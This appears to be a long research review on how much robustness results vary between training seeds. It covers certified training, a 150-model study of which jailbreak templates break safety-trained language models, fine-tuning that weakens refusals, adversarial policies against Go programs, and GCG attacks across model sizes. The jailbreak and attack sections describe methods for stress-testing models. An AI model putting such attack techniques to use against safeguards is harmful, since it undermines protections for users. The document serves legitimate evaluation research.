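Certified training is closer to the methods in Le and Cao's survey. The program computes a limit on the error that any perturbation up to ε could cause and adjusts the weights to reduce this limit, instead of looking for one harmful perturbation. The simplest version, interval bound propagation (IBP), replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take and passes these ranges through the network layer by layer.

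*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) tests IBP with ten seeds at ε = 0.3 on MNIST and on FashionMNIST, a similar set of clothing images. It uses fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units in the previous layer, and convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image.

| Data and network | Mean certified robustness (%) | Lowest and highest (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
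|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 70.7 | 65.0 and 74.0 | 2.45 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 86.1 | 85.0 and 86.8 | 0.56 |
| FashionMNIST, fully connected | 41.5 | 38.8 and 45.0 | 1.82 |
| FashionMNIST, convolutional | 51.3 | 50.0 and 52.2 | 0.86 |

The spread between seeds depends on the architecture even when the training method is the same. On MNIST, the fully connected network's scores varied more than four times as much as the convolutional network's.

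For MNIST, the paper's main results use the highest of the ten scores for both networks. The experimenters had tuned the hyperparameters on that seed, and they note that this would be expected to produce high scores. For the fully connected network, the published 74.0% is 3.3 points above the ten-seed average. A competing method, a variant of CROWN-IBP, reached 70.5% in its single run, so using the average for IBP would cut its lead from 3.5 points to 0.2. The competitor's score may also be inflated, since its settings were tuned too. The paper bases its argument on larger differences between methods, and the experimenters judged that an interval of two standard deviations would not change their conclusions.

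IBP's results vary partly because the ranges it computes from the random initial weights are too wide to give much guidance on how to reduce the error. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) proposes CROWN-IBP, which starts with tighter ranges that take more computation and gradually replaces them with IBP's. Its developers trained ten small MNIST networks five times each, at four values of ε from 0.1 to 0.4. The standard deviation of the verified error, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification, was between 0.008 and 0.9 points.

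*CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark of certified training, which trains networks to be provably robust, tests six methods with three seeds each. Certified accuracy is the share of images proven to be classified correctly under any perturbation up to size ε. Its standard deviation between seeds was 0.03 to 0.21 points on MNIST and 0.09 to 0.68 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, certified accuracy varied more than ordinary accuracy for three of the six methods and less for the other three.

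Part of the contrast with Le and Cao's networks arises because certification falls more steeply in theirs as ε grows. After CROWN-IBP training at ε = 0.4, a large MNIST network had a verified error of 7.01% at ε = 0.3 and 12.84% at ε = 0.4. Increasing ε by a third thus raised its error by about 6 points, whereas the same proportional increase reduced certification of Le and Cao's MNIST networks by 59 points on average. Steepness therefore differs by a factor of ten, but the standard deviations differ by a factor of 30 or more, so the margins probably also vary less after certified training, as one would expect if that training constrains them. This estimate is rough because the networks in the two studies differ in architecture and size.

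### What the spread implies for the eleven papers

Le and Cao showed that certified robustness can vary greatly between seeds in networks with ordinary training, at values of ε where many inputs lie near the threshold. Treating the result from one such network as typical of its architecture could therefore produce an error of tens of points. The eleven surveyed papers, however, propose methods meant to increase certified robustness. On MNIST, researchers usually test certified training at an ε of 0.1 or more, at least 12 times as large as any value in Le and Cao's experiment. The standard deviation of 28.9 points from ordinary training at ε = 0.007 therefore cannot be used as an estimate of the seed variance of these methods.

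Direct measurements of variation between seeds exist for two of the eleven. One is CROWN-IBP, the source of the largest gain in the survey. Le and Cao list its paper as reporting no confidence intervals, although an appendix gives the means and standard deviations from the five repeated runs. The other is SABR, which computes IBP's ranges for a small region around a harmful perturbation instead of for all permitted perturbations. In the *CTBENCH* runs on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, SABR reached 63.62% (standard deviation 0.22 points) and CROWN-IBP reached 56.69% (standard deviation 0.58 points). Variation between seeds does not explain this gap of 6.9 points, which is about 11 times the standard deviation of a difference between two single runs. The gap would still be nearly four times that standard deviation if both methods' spreads were three times as large as estimated from the three seeds.

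Variation between seeds could explain small gains. MTL-IBP, a newer method that trains on a weighted mix of the certified and adversarial errors, reached 64.00% in the same experiments, with a standard deviation of 0.37 points. Its lead over SABR is 0.38 points. If these averages and spreads are right, SABR would come out ahead in about one in five comparisons between single runs. The smallest gain in Le and Cao's survey is 2.04 points, which is large compared with most of the spreads after certified training but less than one standard deviation for the fully connected MNIST network. Several of the other surveyed papers certify robustness differently, for example by limiting how quickly a network's output can change as its input changes, and measuring how much those methods vary would require repeated runs.

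Le and Cao's doubts about progress in the field may still be justified for another reason. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) gave each certified training method the same budget for an automated hyperparameter search. They compared the methods over the whole range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy, since a method can gain in one by giving up some of the other. Many published settings turned out to be poorly tuned, and the advances of recent years were much smaller than the original papers had suggested, especially at larger values of ε. More seeds would not have revealed this problem, as is true of any unequal tuning. No method was best across the whole range. SABR generally did better where ordinary accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy was high.

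## How much do safety-trained language models differ between runs?

Two safety-trained language models can differ because of their data, their pretraining runs or their post-training runs.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied pretraining alone, comparing ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined the initial weights and the order of the training text. Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar for nearly all runs of the same size, but individual answers were less stable. Agreement between runs of the same size, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

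Two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters were clear outliers. Their training error suddenly jumped, and they ended with unusually low accuracy. None of the 40 runs of smaller models did this. If the ten large runs are typical, someone who trains only one model of that size has a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

These models had no safety training, so the experiment doesn't show whether two runs would refuse the same requests. Chang and colleagues examined that question in the jailbreak study introduced earlier.

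### An experiment with 150 models

Chang and colleagues started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models that includes one-billion-parameter models for 25 pretraining datasets. Some datasets come from different sources, while others are differently filtered or mixed versions of the same text. Each dataset has three pretraining runs with different seeds, each on 100 billion tokens (word fragments).

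The researchers post-trained each of the 75 pretrained models twice, using different seeds that changed only the order of the examples. The models first learned from about 866,000 example conversations, including about 111,000 on safety, and then from pairs of better and worse answers. This is a nested design, because each dataset has its own pretraining runs and each run has its own post-trained models.

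All 150 models responded to 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times each, and a judge model labelled the refusals. This gave each model 3,212 non-refusal rates, one per prompt. The researchers compared these rates between models using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two models' rates lie exactly on a rising straight line when plotted against each other and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Adding five percentage points to all of one model's rates leaves the correlation unchanged, so it measures whether two models tend to fail to refuse the same prompts, but not whether one of them fails more often.

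A rate based on 20 answers has a standard error of up to 0.11, so even two identical models would have a correlation below 1. To correct for this, the researchers first measured how well each model agreed with itself. They split its 20 answers per prompt into two sets of ten, calculated the rates from each set, and correlated the two lists. If h is this correlation, the reliability of the rates based on all 20 answers is

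ρ = 2h / (1 + h)

For example, if h is 0.90, ρ is 0.947. The correlation between models a and b, corrected for noise, is then

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(ρₐρᵦ)

For models that shared a pretraining run on the study's main dataset, the observed correlation averaged 0.930. Correcting for their reliabilities, which were about 0.945, raised it to 0.984. For models from different pretraining runs on that dataset, the same correction raised the average from 0.767 to 0.811.

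### Which prompts break a model

The averages over all 25 datasets were almost the same as on the main one.

| What differs between the two models | Mean corrected correlation | Lowest and highest pair |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 0.966 and 0.994 |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 0.716 and 0.857 |
| Pretraining run and dataset | 0.779 | 0.456 and 0.863 |

Changing the order of the post-training examples barely affected which prompts worked. Changing the pretraining run had a large effect, and changing the data as well added little. The squared correlation between two models' rates, which is the share of the variance in one model's rates that the other's can predict, is 97% for models from the same pretraining run, 66% for different runs on the same data, and 61% for different runs on different data. The averages were in this order for all 25 datasets.

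The small effect of the data partly reflects which datasets DataDecide contains. One keeps only the 3% of documents that a quality filter rated highest, and models trained on it had an average correlation of just 0.647 with models trained on the other datasets. A collection with more such unusual datasets would show a larger effect.

Part of the 0.811 correlation is agreement that almost any two models would show, because some requests are easy to refuse and some jailbreak wordings work on nearly everything. To remove this part, Chang and colleagues used 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates (fixed wordings that can be wrapped around different requests). They estimated each template's strength and each request's difficulty and subtracted both from the rates. The correlation was then 0.946 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.421 for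 different runs on the same data, and 0.365 for different data. Different runs on the same data therefore agree only weakly on which combinations of template and request work.

The remaining variation is distinctive enough to identify a run. The researchers took one model from each of the 75 pretraining runs and searched for the run's other model by comparing non-refusal rates. They found the right one every time, and 98% of the time when they used only 50 randomly chosen prompts. They also tried to identify which dataset models from a held-out pretraining run had been trained on, and succeeded in 24 of 50 cases.

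Part of the difference between runs can be traced to how far a model's internal activity on each prompt lies along a single direction, defined by the difference between its average activity on harmful and harmless instructions. For each prompt, the researchers replaced one model's value along this direction with the value from a model from another pretraining run. This raised the correlation between the two models about halfway to the level found between models from the same run. Using values from other prompts lowered the correlation. The experiment covered twelve pairings of models, all trained on the main dataset.

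The judge could have inflated the agreement between models from the same pretraining run by making the same mistake on their nearly identical answers. Two of the researchers therefore labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. On these answers, the average correlation (without the noise correction) was 0.156 higher between models from the same run than between models from different runs, with a 95% interval from 0.036 to 0.294. With the judge's labels, the difference was 0.203. The effect of the pretraining run is therefore not created by the judge, though the judge may exaggerate it.

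The gap between the same run and different runs was also nearly unchanged when the researchers used other safety data for post-training. It was somewhat larger in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters (0.204 and 0.211) than in models with one billion (0.171). But all these models belong to one family and had nearly the same post-training, so the results don't show how large the gap would be in much larger models or with a different kind of safety training.

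### The same pretraining seed, run again

In these comparisons, a new pretraining seed always meant a new pretraining run. To separate their effects, Chang and colleagues repeated one of the DataDecide runs twice on their own hardware, with the original seed, bit-for-bit identical initial weights and the same data order. They then gave each pretrained model the same post-training with four seeds.

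Models from the original run and from its same-seed repeats had an average correlation of 0.844 on this dataset, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds and 0.985 for models that share a pretraining run. Sharing a seed therefore closed only about 18% of the gap between the last two figures, whereas it would have closed nearly all of it if the seed determined the outcome. On harmless prompts, models with the same pretraining seed agreed slightly less than models with different ones. The researchers repeated only one seed on one dataset, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

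In short test runs from the same seed, the weights differed by a few millionths of their overall size after the first training step and by about 2% after 100 steps. At the end of a full repeat, the distance from the original run's weights was 94% of the distance between two runs with different seeds. Runs diverged even without a change of hardware. The two repeats ran on the same type of GPU, but their models agreed with each other only slightly more than with those of the original run (0.851, compared with about 0.84).

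The researchers also trained one model that shared only its initial weights with the original run, and another that shared only its data order. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

A pretraining seed sets how a run begins and the order of its training data, but it doesn't determine which model results. If a paper reports results "for seed 42", another team that trains from seed 42 may get a model that breaks on different prompts, so they need the original weights to study the same model. The term "seed variance" is also slightly misleading, because much the same variation would appear if every run used the same seed.

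Post-training was much more repeatable. Chang and colleagues post-trained twelve models a second time, using the same pretrained models and seeds but distributing the computation differently across GPUs. The corrected correlation between the first and second versions was 0.9999. This fits Kwok and colleagues' earlier finding that small weight changes matter most at the very start of training, since post-training starts from an already trained network.

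### How often a model breaks

Studies that compare two training methods usually report overall attack success rates, not which prompts succeeded. The dataset has more influence on the overall rate than on which prompts succeed. Chang and colleagues averaged each model's non-refusal rates over all the jailbreak prompts and split the variance of these averages by source. After correction for the judge's errors, the dataset accounted for 49% of the variance, the pretraining run for 32%, and the post-training seed for 19%, so slightly more than half came from the runs. With only 25 datasets, the 95% intervals are wide: 12% to 70% for the dataset, 16% to 59% for the pretraining run, and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed.

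The split also depends on how the answers are labelled. The following shares use the two judges' labels without correction.

| Labels | Dataset | Pretraining run | Post-training seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main judge (WildGuard) | 51% | 31% | 18% |
| Second judge (Qwen3Guard) | 23% | 49% | 28% |
| Only answers on which both judges agree | 38% | 39% | 23% |

With the second judge, the pretraining run appears to matter about twice as much as the data. There is no strong reason to prefer the main judge's result. In an audit with human labels, the two judges had similar overall accuracy, and the second was right in about 60% of the cases where they disagreed.

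When the main judge errs, it usually labels a refusal as a non-refusal. The researchers checked a sample of answers from the 150 models and confirmed only 53% of the non-refusals the judge had labelled, though it had caught nearly all the real non-refusals. This error does little harm to comparisons if it affects all models equally, but the audit had only about 16 answers per dataset, too few to check this. If the judge misses more refusals in the style of answer that some datasets produce, its errors cause part of the apparent effect of the data.

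On the main judge's uncorrected scale, the standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points between datasets, 2.7 between pretraining runs on the same data, and 2.1 between post-training seeds. The limited number of answers per prompt contributed only 0.15 points, so collecting more answers would hardly have helped. A single model's rate estimates the average for its dataset with a standard error of 3.44 points, nearly as large as the standard deviation between datasets. Using three pretraining runs per dataset would reduce this error to about 2 points.

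Chang and colleagues then checked how often comparing single models would put two datasets in the wrong order, judged by the datasets' six-model averages. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they compared every combination of one model from each. The order was reversed in 23.4% of these comparisons, as mentioned earlier. The figure was 45% for the pairs with the closest averages and below 1% for those furthest apart.

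The reversal formula given earlier predicts arctan(3.44/3.5)/π, or 24.7%. The match is only approximate, because two of the formula's assumptions fail and the resulting errors partly cancel. The formula assumes that we know the true order of the datasets, but the experiment used the order given by six-model averages, which include the models being compared. Chang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that including them makes agreement more likely. If the formula's other assumptions held, this overlap would lower the expected share of reversals to about 20%.

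The formula also assumes that the datasets' averages are normally distributed, but the dataset with the strict quality filter is an outlier. Its average non-refusal rate, as scored by the judge, was 66.4%, compared with 57.6% for the next highest. This one dataset accounts for much of the 3.5-point spread. The other 24 are closer together, so comparing single models reverses their order more often than the formula predicts. Allowing for both effects gives an expected share of about 24%. The 95% interval for the observed share is 17.6% to 29.3%, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these predictions.

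### Which attack looks strongest

Researchers also use single models to find out which attacks work best. Chang and colleagues ranked the 91 attack templates by their success on each model. The same template worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that differed only in their post-training seed (95% interval 55% to 79%), but in only 27% of pairs that came from different pretraining runs on the same data (95% interval 19% to 35%).

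A tiny difference can change which template ranks first, especially as each template's success rate is measured on only 5 to 24 prompts. Larger differences were also unreliable. If one template beat another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed 25.3% of the time on a model from a different pretraining run on the same data. When only the post-training seed changed, the order reversed 2.2% of the time. Even leads of more than 20 points reversed 8.9% of the time between pretraining runs.

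The templates' rankings were still similar across models. After correction for noise, the rank correlation between their success rates was 0.74 for different pretraining runs on the same data and 0.98 for different post-training seeds. Attacks that worked well on one model usually worked on the others too. The 10% of prompts that broke one model most often broke a model from another pretraining run on the same data 93% as often, and a model from the same pretraining run 99% as often.

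The missing 7% can bias a comparison of robustness. Suppose an evaluator searches for the prompts that work best against model A, then uses them to test both A and B. Model B will tend to look more robust, even if both models have the same configuration, because the evaluator chose the prompts for A's weaknesses. Chang and colleagues selected the prompts using half of the first model's answers and measured its rate on the other half, so luck in sampling the answers doesn't explain the difference.

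### Changing only the fine-tuning seed

Many developers fine-tune an existing model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even if the data are harmless. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much this effect varies with the seed. They fine-tuned two models, with about one billion and seven billion parameters, on each of two general instruction datasets without safety-related questions. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, and tested the model after each of five passes through the data. The harmfulness score was the share of 440 unsafe instructions that the model carried out, according to an automatic judge.

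Fine-tuning substantially raised the score for all four combinations, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. After four passes through the same data, the smaller model scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This gap of about 9 points was the largest within any of the 20 sets of five models. Some of it comes from the test rather than from training, because the model generated one partly random answer to each instruction, which adds a standard deviation of up to 2 points to each score. In the experiment of Chang and colleagues, the standard deviation between post-training seeds was 2.1 points, which implies a typical gap of about 5 points between the highest and lowest of five models.

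Fraser and colleagues also tested the effect of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable word. Averaged over the five seeds, the smaller model was more harmful at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges of scores for the two settings overlapped considerably, so a researcher who had fine-tuned only one model could have reached the opposite conclusion.

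## What have single-run comparisons of architectures established?

One beaten model is enough to prove an existence claim, that a model of its architecture can be beaten in a certain way. A comparative claim is that one architecture is more robust than another, perhaps by a certain amount. It concerns each architecture's average over all the runs it could produce, so the evidence for it depends on how much those runs vary.

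Finding a vulnerable model shows that the weakness exists, but not how common it is. Suppose that a share p of all runs of a configuration yields vulnerable models. The chance that n independent runs are all vulnerable is then pⁿ. If an experimenter trains n models and beats every one, values of p for which pⁿ is below 5% are implausible, so p is probably at least 0.05^(1/n). This lower limit is only 5% for one beaten model, and rises to 37% for three out of three, 55% for five out of five and 74% for ten out of ten. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because adversaries can get stuck in training and miss a weakness that exists.

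### A Go program without convolution

KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, trains by playing against itself. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search, whose size is measured in visits. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an adversary that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits per move. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. Otherwise, the adversary plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

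This cyclic attack also worked against five other strong Go programs, including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. They probably all use convolutional networks, which compute the output at each point of the board from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group of stones is safe, and that this rule might fail for large rings.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by replacing the convolutional layers with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, however far apart. The strongest of these networks had 16 layers and learned only from games that transformers had played. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, beat this network in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After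 further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, still with a cyclic attack.

A single transformer with this weakness refutes the claim that only convolutional networks have it. This holds even if the run was unusually unlucky, and whether the true win rate is 78% or 60%. The transformer also misjudged a ring on a small 11 × 11 board, even though distances there are short.

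Convolution could still make the weakness more likely or more severe without being necessary for it. Tseng and colleagues name self-play training as a likely remaining cause, but the experiment does not isolate that either. The transformer also kept KataGo's input features and output layers, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would not have the weakness.

Ranking the two architectures would require much more evidence. The win rates below all come from strong adversaries that had trained against the program they played or an earlier version of it.

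| Program attacked | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (convolutional) | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 (convolutional) | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (convolutional, with some training against cyclic attacks) | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 (convolutional, with some training against cyclic attacks) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer looks more robust than a convolutional network in some rows and less robust in others. The programs also differ greatly in playing strength. The May 2024 version of KataGo has an estimated rating of 3,967 with only 64 visits, nearly matching the transformer's 3,974 at 65,536 visits. The transformer's adversary also used more than four times as much computation as its victim, while the 2022 version's adversary used about a tenth as much as its victim.

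In a fairer comparison, described in the appendices, Tseng and colleagues trained a small convolutional network from scratch in much the same way as the transformers. It had 10 blocks of layers and 3 million weights, and was about as strong as an 8-layer transformer with 15 million weights. Both kinds of network became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger, so playing strength is a confound. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower strength, and the researchers suggest that transformers "may be marginally more robust" at equal strength.

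That suggestion rests on one convolutional run and one lineage of transformers. The researchers trained the transformers in succession, with 4, 8 and 16 layers. Each larger network began with new random weights and first learned from games its predecessors had played. Its vulnerability was low at the start and rose quickly as it learned from those games. The weakness appeared three times from new initial weights, but the three runs were not independent because they shared training games. The many checkpoints along each curve are not independent replications either, since they come from the same runs.

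With one run per architecture, a 10-point gap in the adversary's win rate would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the standard deviation between seeds were below 10/(1.96 × √2), or 3.6 points. The experiment gives no estimate of that standard deviation, so even a gap measured at equal playing strength could not show which architecture is more robust.

### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

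Researchers in image classification have disputed the robustness of the same two architectures for longer. In a literature survey, Tseng and colleagues list five studies that found vision transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks, either to adversarial perturbations or to unfamiliar kinds of image, and five that contest this. Another study found transformers more vulnerable to attacks that alter a single patch of the image, so which architecture is more robust may also depend on the attack.

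Much of the dispute is about training recipes, which include the data augmentation, the optimizer (the rule for updating the weights) and the number of passes through the data. Researchers usually compared transformers with convolutional networks trained with older recipes. In *Are Transformers More Robust than CNNs?* (2021), Bai, Mei and colleagues argued that earlier comparisons had also used models of different sizes. They trained both architectures under a common setup and found that convolutional networks trained with the transformers' recipe could match transformers against adversarial attacks. Transformers still did better on images unlike the training data, which Bai and colleagues attributed mainly to the architecture.

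Two later papers questioned this remaining advantage. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto, Torr and Dokania, 2022) compared transformers with recent convolutional networks and found no clear winner. In *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2023), Wang, Bai and colleagues gave convolutional networks some features typical of transformers by dividing the input into patches, enlarging the filters, and removing some of the layers that rescale or transform intermediate results. These networks were at least as robust as transformers on unfamiliar images, although they had no mechanism for exchanging information between all patches. Transformers' advantage may therefore come from one of several design choices that usually occur together.

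The seed measurements reported earlier suggest how much luck could contribute to the difference between two single runs. For Jordan's ImageNet networks, true accuracy on sketches had a standard deviation of 0.257 points between runs, so two runs would differ by no more than about 0.7 points 95% of the time. For networks with single-step adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.54 points, which gives a limit of about 1.5 points. If transformers and large ImageNet models vary by similar amounts, luck could explain a lead of a point or less under attack, but not one of several points.

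These limits may be too low for ordinarily trained networks, which were attacked in many of the comparisons. Le and Cao found that the certified robustness of such networks varied much more at values of ε where many images were close to the threshold. Comparing robust accuracy at several values of ε would help, since a difference that appears at only one value is more likely to come from a small shift in margins.

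Seeds also don't explain the pattern of the disagreement well, because the transformers' advantage against attacks disappeared when researchers trained both kinds of model with the same recipe. Differences in recipe are a systematic confound, like unequal tuning. Most of the disagreement therefore probably comes from differences in recipes and in which features count as part of the architecture, with seeds changing the outcome only when results are close. The number of studies on each side is weak evidence, because studies that download the same published model share the chance effects of its single training run.

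### One run for each of 6,466 architectures

Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023), in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, tested a whole family of architectures instead of comparing two. They attacked every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a public collection of image classifiers for research on automated architecture design. The networks share an outer structure and differ in a small repeated component, the cell. Each of a cell's six connections performs one of five operations: a 1 × 1 convolution, a 3 × 3 convolution, averaging over neighbouring pixels, passing the input on unchanged, or passing nothing on. This gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible cells, which produce 6,466 distinct networks.

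The researchers evaluated 19,398 networks from the collection, one per architecture on each of three datasets, using four attacks at up to 11 perturbation sizes. All the networks were trained with the same ordinary, non-adversarial scheme.

The main evidence that architecture matters comes from 408 cells with the same number of weights, each with exactly two 3 × 3 convolutions and no 1 × 1 convolutions. Their accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over all attacks, ranged from about 20% to 41%. Jung and colleagues conclude that careful design can double a network's robustness.

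The spread of scores across the 408 single runs reflects both architecture and luck in training. If all 408 architectures were equally robust on average and the run effects were normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 5.9σ. Luck alone would then explain the observed gap of 21 points if σ were about 3.5 points. If σ is smaller, architecture must account for the rest. The table is based on the assumption that scores are roughly normal with a total standard deviation of 3.5 points.

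| Seed standard deviation σ (points) | Share of variance due to architecture | Expected true gap between top and bottom architecture (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 21 |
| 1 | 92% | 19 |
| 2 | 67% | 14 |
| 3 | 27% | 6 |

The true gap is smaller than the observed one because the top architecture was probably lucky and the bottom one unlucky. The adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 suggest that the first row applies, but this is uncertain because ordinary training constrains margins less. Averaging over many values of ε reduces the effect of any single threshold, so spreads as large as those in Le and Cao are unlikely here. Architecture probably explains most of the gap, but testing the claim that design alone can double robustness requires repeated runs of the best and worst cells.

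Single runs are less useful for ranking individual cells. With 408 scores in a range of 21 points, adjacent scores differ by 0.05 points on average, so a σ of 0.5 points would shuffle their order. The top cell in such a list is likely to score lower when retrained.

The same data can support conclusions about features that many cells share. None of the 20 most robust of the 408 cells had a convolution on either of two particular connections, one of which links the cell's input directly to its output. If the two convolutions were equally likely to be on any of the six connections, 40% of cells would avoid both of these. The chance that 20 randomly chosen cells would all do so is 0.4²⁰, or about one in 90 million. The true share among the 408 cells may differ from 40% because duplicates have been removed, but this would hardly change the conclusion. Luck in training does not depend on where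 the convolutions are, so it cannot easily create such a pattern. Each cell has only one run, but each feature occurs in many runs, so the run effects average out. Jung and colleagues hypothesize that stacking convolutions one after the other improves robustness, which would explain the pattern.

The paper also compares automated search methods by how robust the architectures they find are, but it repeats the wrong step. It averages each method's results over 100 runs of the search, which looks up stored scores without retraining any network. Searching for accuracy under a simple one-step attack instead of ordinary accuracy raised the result of one method, local search, from 18.74% to 23.18% under a stronger attack. The 100 runs make these averages precise, but if a lucky training run inflated a cell's stored score, every search that finds the cell uses the same inflated score.

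### Model size as the compared factor

Studies of model size face a similar problem, because large language models are too expensive to pretrain repeatedly. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) examined whether larger models are harder to attack. They used Pythia, a family of ten published models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They turned the models into classifiers by replacing the last layer and fine-tuning each one on 20,000 examples of a task, such as recognizing spam or judging whether a film review is positive.

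The main attack, GCG, adds ten tokens to a text and repeatedly changes them to push the classifier towards the wrong answer. The attack success rate includes only texts that the model classified correctly before the attack, so a small model's ordinary mistakes don't count as a lack of robustness. The classification results are medians over at least three seeds, with a band from the lowest to the highest.

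These bands cannot include variation between pretraining runs. Pythia provides one pretraining run for each of its ten sizes, so the seeds can only affect what happens after pretraining. A comparison of two Pythia sizes therefore still relies on a single pretraining seed per size, even if each size has three or more fine-tuned models.

How much this matters for these classifiers is unknown, but the safety-trained models of Chang and colleagues give a rough idea. Their average non-refusal rates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between pretraining runs and 2.1 between post-training seeds. An average over three post-training seeds would therefore appear to have a standard error of 1.2 points. Including the variation between pretraining runs raises it to √(2.7² + 2.1²/3), or 3.0 points, so a band across seeds would greatly understate the uncertainty. The difference between two sizes would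 have a standard error of 4.2 points.

Some differences are much larger than that. On film reviews, GCG succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. Variation between runs would have to be many times greater than in the models of Chang and colleagues to produce this gap.

On the spam task, however, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. This disproves the claim that a larger model is always more robust, but it doesn't show that models of the larger size are less robust on average, since one unusual pretraining run could reverse the order. In the *PolyPythias* experiment, two of ten runs at 410 million parameters were clear outliers in ordinary accuracy. Researchers could fine-tune and attack all ten runs at each of the experiment's five sizes to measure how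 much robustness varies between pretraining runs, at least for small models.

A trend over many model sizes is more reliable than a comparison of two. If a researcher fits a straight line through ten sizes, the scatter around it estimates how much single models vary, including variation from pretraining. A line through two sizes always fits perfectly, so it gives no such estimate. This method assumes the true trend is straight, because any curvature also appears as scatter. Howe and colleagues describe the trend they observed as noisy and dependent on the task. When the task was to compare the lengths of two words, size made no apparent difference.

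In the Qwen2.5 chat models, which their developer had already safety-trained, robustness to harmful requests rose steadily with size. If size had no effect, the five models would fall in this order by chance once in 120 times (1/5!). The error bars reflect only the number of test questions, and each size is a single model. The rise is fair evidence of a trend in this family, but the cause could be size or something that changed with it, such as how the developer trained each model.

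### A benchmark whose leaders persisted

In some fields, the differences between architectures are large enough to identify the best one from single runs. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) tested models that predict future measurements from past ones, using datasets on air quality in Beijing, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic. They corrupted the input with eight simulated sensor faults, including noise, drift, sudden spikes and missing data, which were random rather than chosen by an attacker.

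Each model has three measures: its mean squared error on clean input, its error under the fault that harmed it most, and its degradation, which is the second divided by the first. A degradation of 2 means that the worst fault doubles the error. Across four datasets, the three measures give 12 comparisons, each with a leading architecture.

The main results come from one seed, but the researchers repeated training with two more. Each seed also controlled a new search over up to 40 hyperparameter settings per architecture and dataset, so the final models could differ in their settings as well as through random variation in training. Repeating both the search and the training is a harder test than changing only the training seed. The researchers retrained five architectures but kept the two reference models fixed. These were a simple rule that repeats past values and a large pretrained forecasting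 model.

Each of the 12 leaders was the same for all three seeds. On the electricity dataset, the full ranking of the five retrained architectures by degradation was also unchanged. The standard deviation between seeds there was about 0.009, compared with 0.084 between the architectures' averages. The reversal formula from earlier predicts that single runs would put two architectures in the wrong order in only 3.5% of comparisons.

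Three seeds still leave some doubt. None of the eight repetitions, two additional seeds for each dataset, changed any of the leaders. If these repetitions can be treated as independent and equally likely to produce a change, the calculation at the start of this section suggests that a new seed would leave all three leaders on a dataset unchanged at least 69% of the time.

The results were less stable below first place. The following are the degradation values for the leaders on two datasets and for the architectures that varied most.

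| Dataset and architecture | Seed 42 | Seed 1001 | Seed 1002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air quality, TSMixer (leader) | 1.153 | 1.198 | 1.171 |
| Air quality, PatchTST | 1.376 | 3.460 | 1.347 |
| Wind turbine, GRU (leader) | 1.064 | 1.081 | 1.068 |
| Wind turbine, TSMixer | 1.256 | 1.127 | 1.469 |

Across the three seeds, PatchTST (a transformer) ranked fifth, last and fourth on air quality among the seven models, including the two fixed ones. TSMixer, which led on that dataset, ranked fifth, second and last on the wind turbine. A study that used only seed 1001 would have reported that PatchTST's error more than triples under the worst fault, but with the other two seeds it rises by about a third. In 18 of the 20 combinations of retrained architecture and dataset, degradation varied by at most 0.118 across the seeds, so a researcher who repeated only those would have missed the larger variation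 in the other two.

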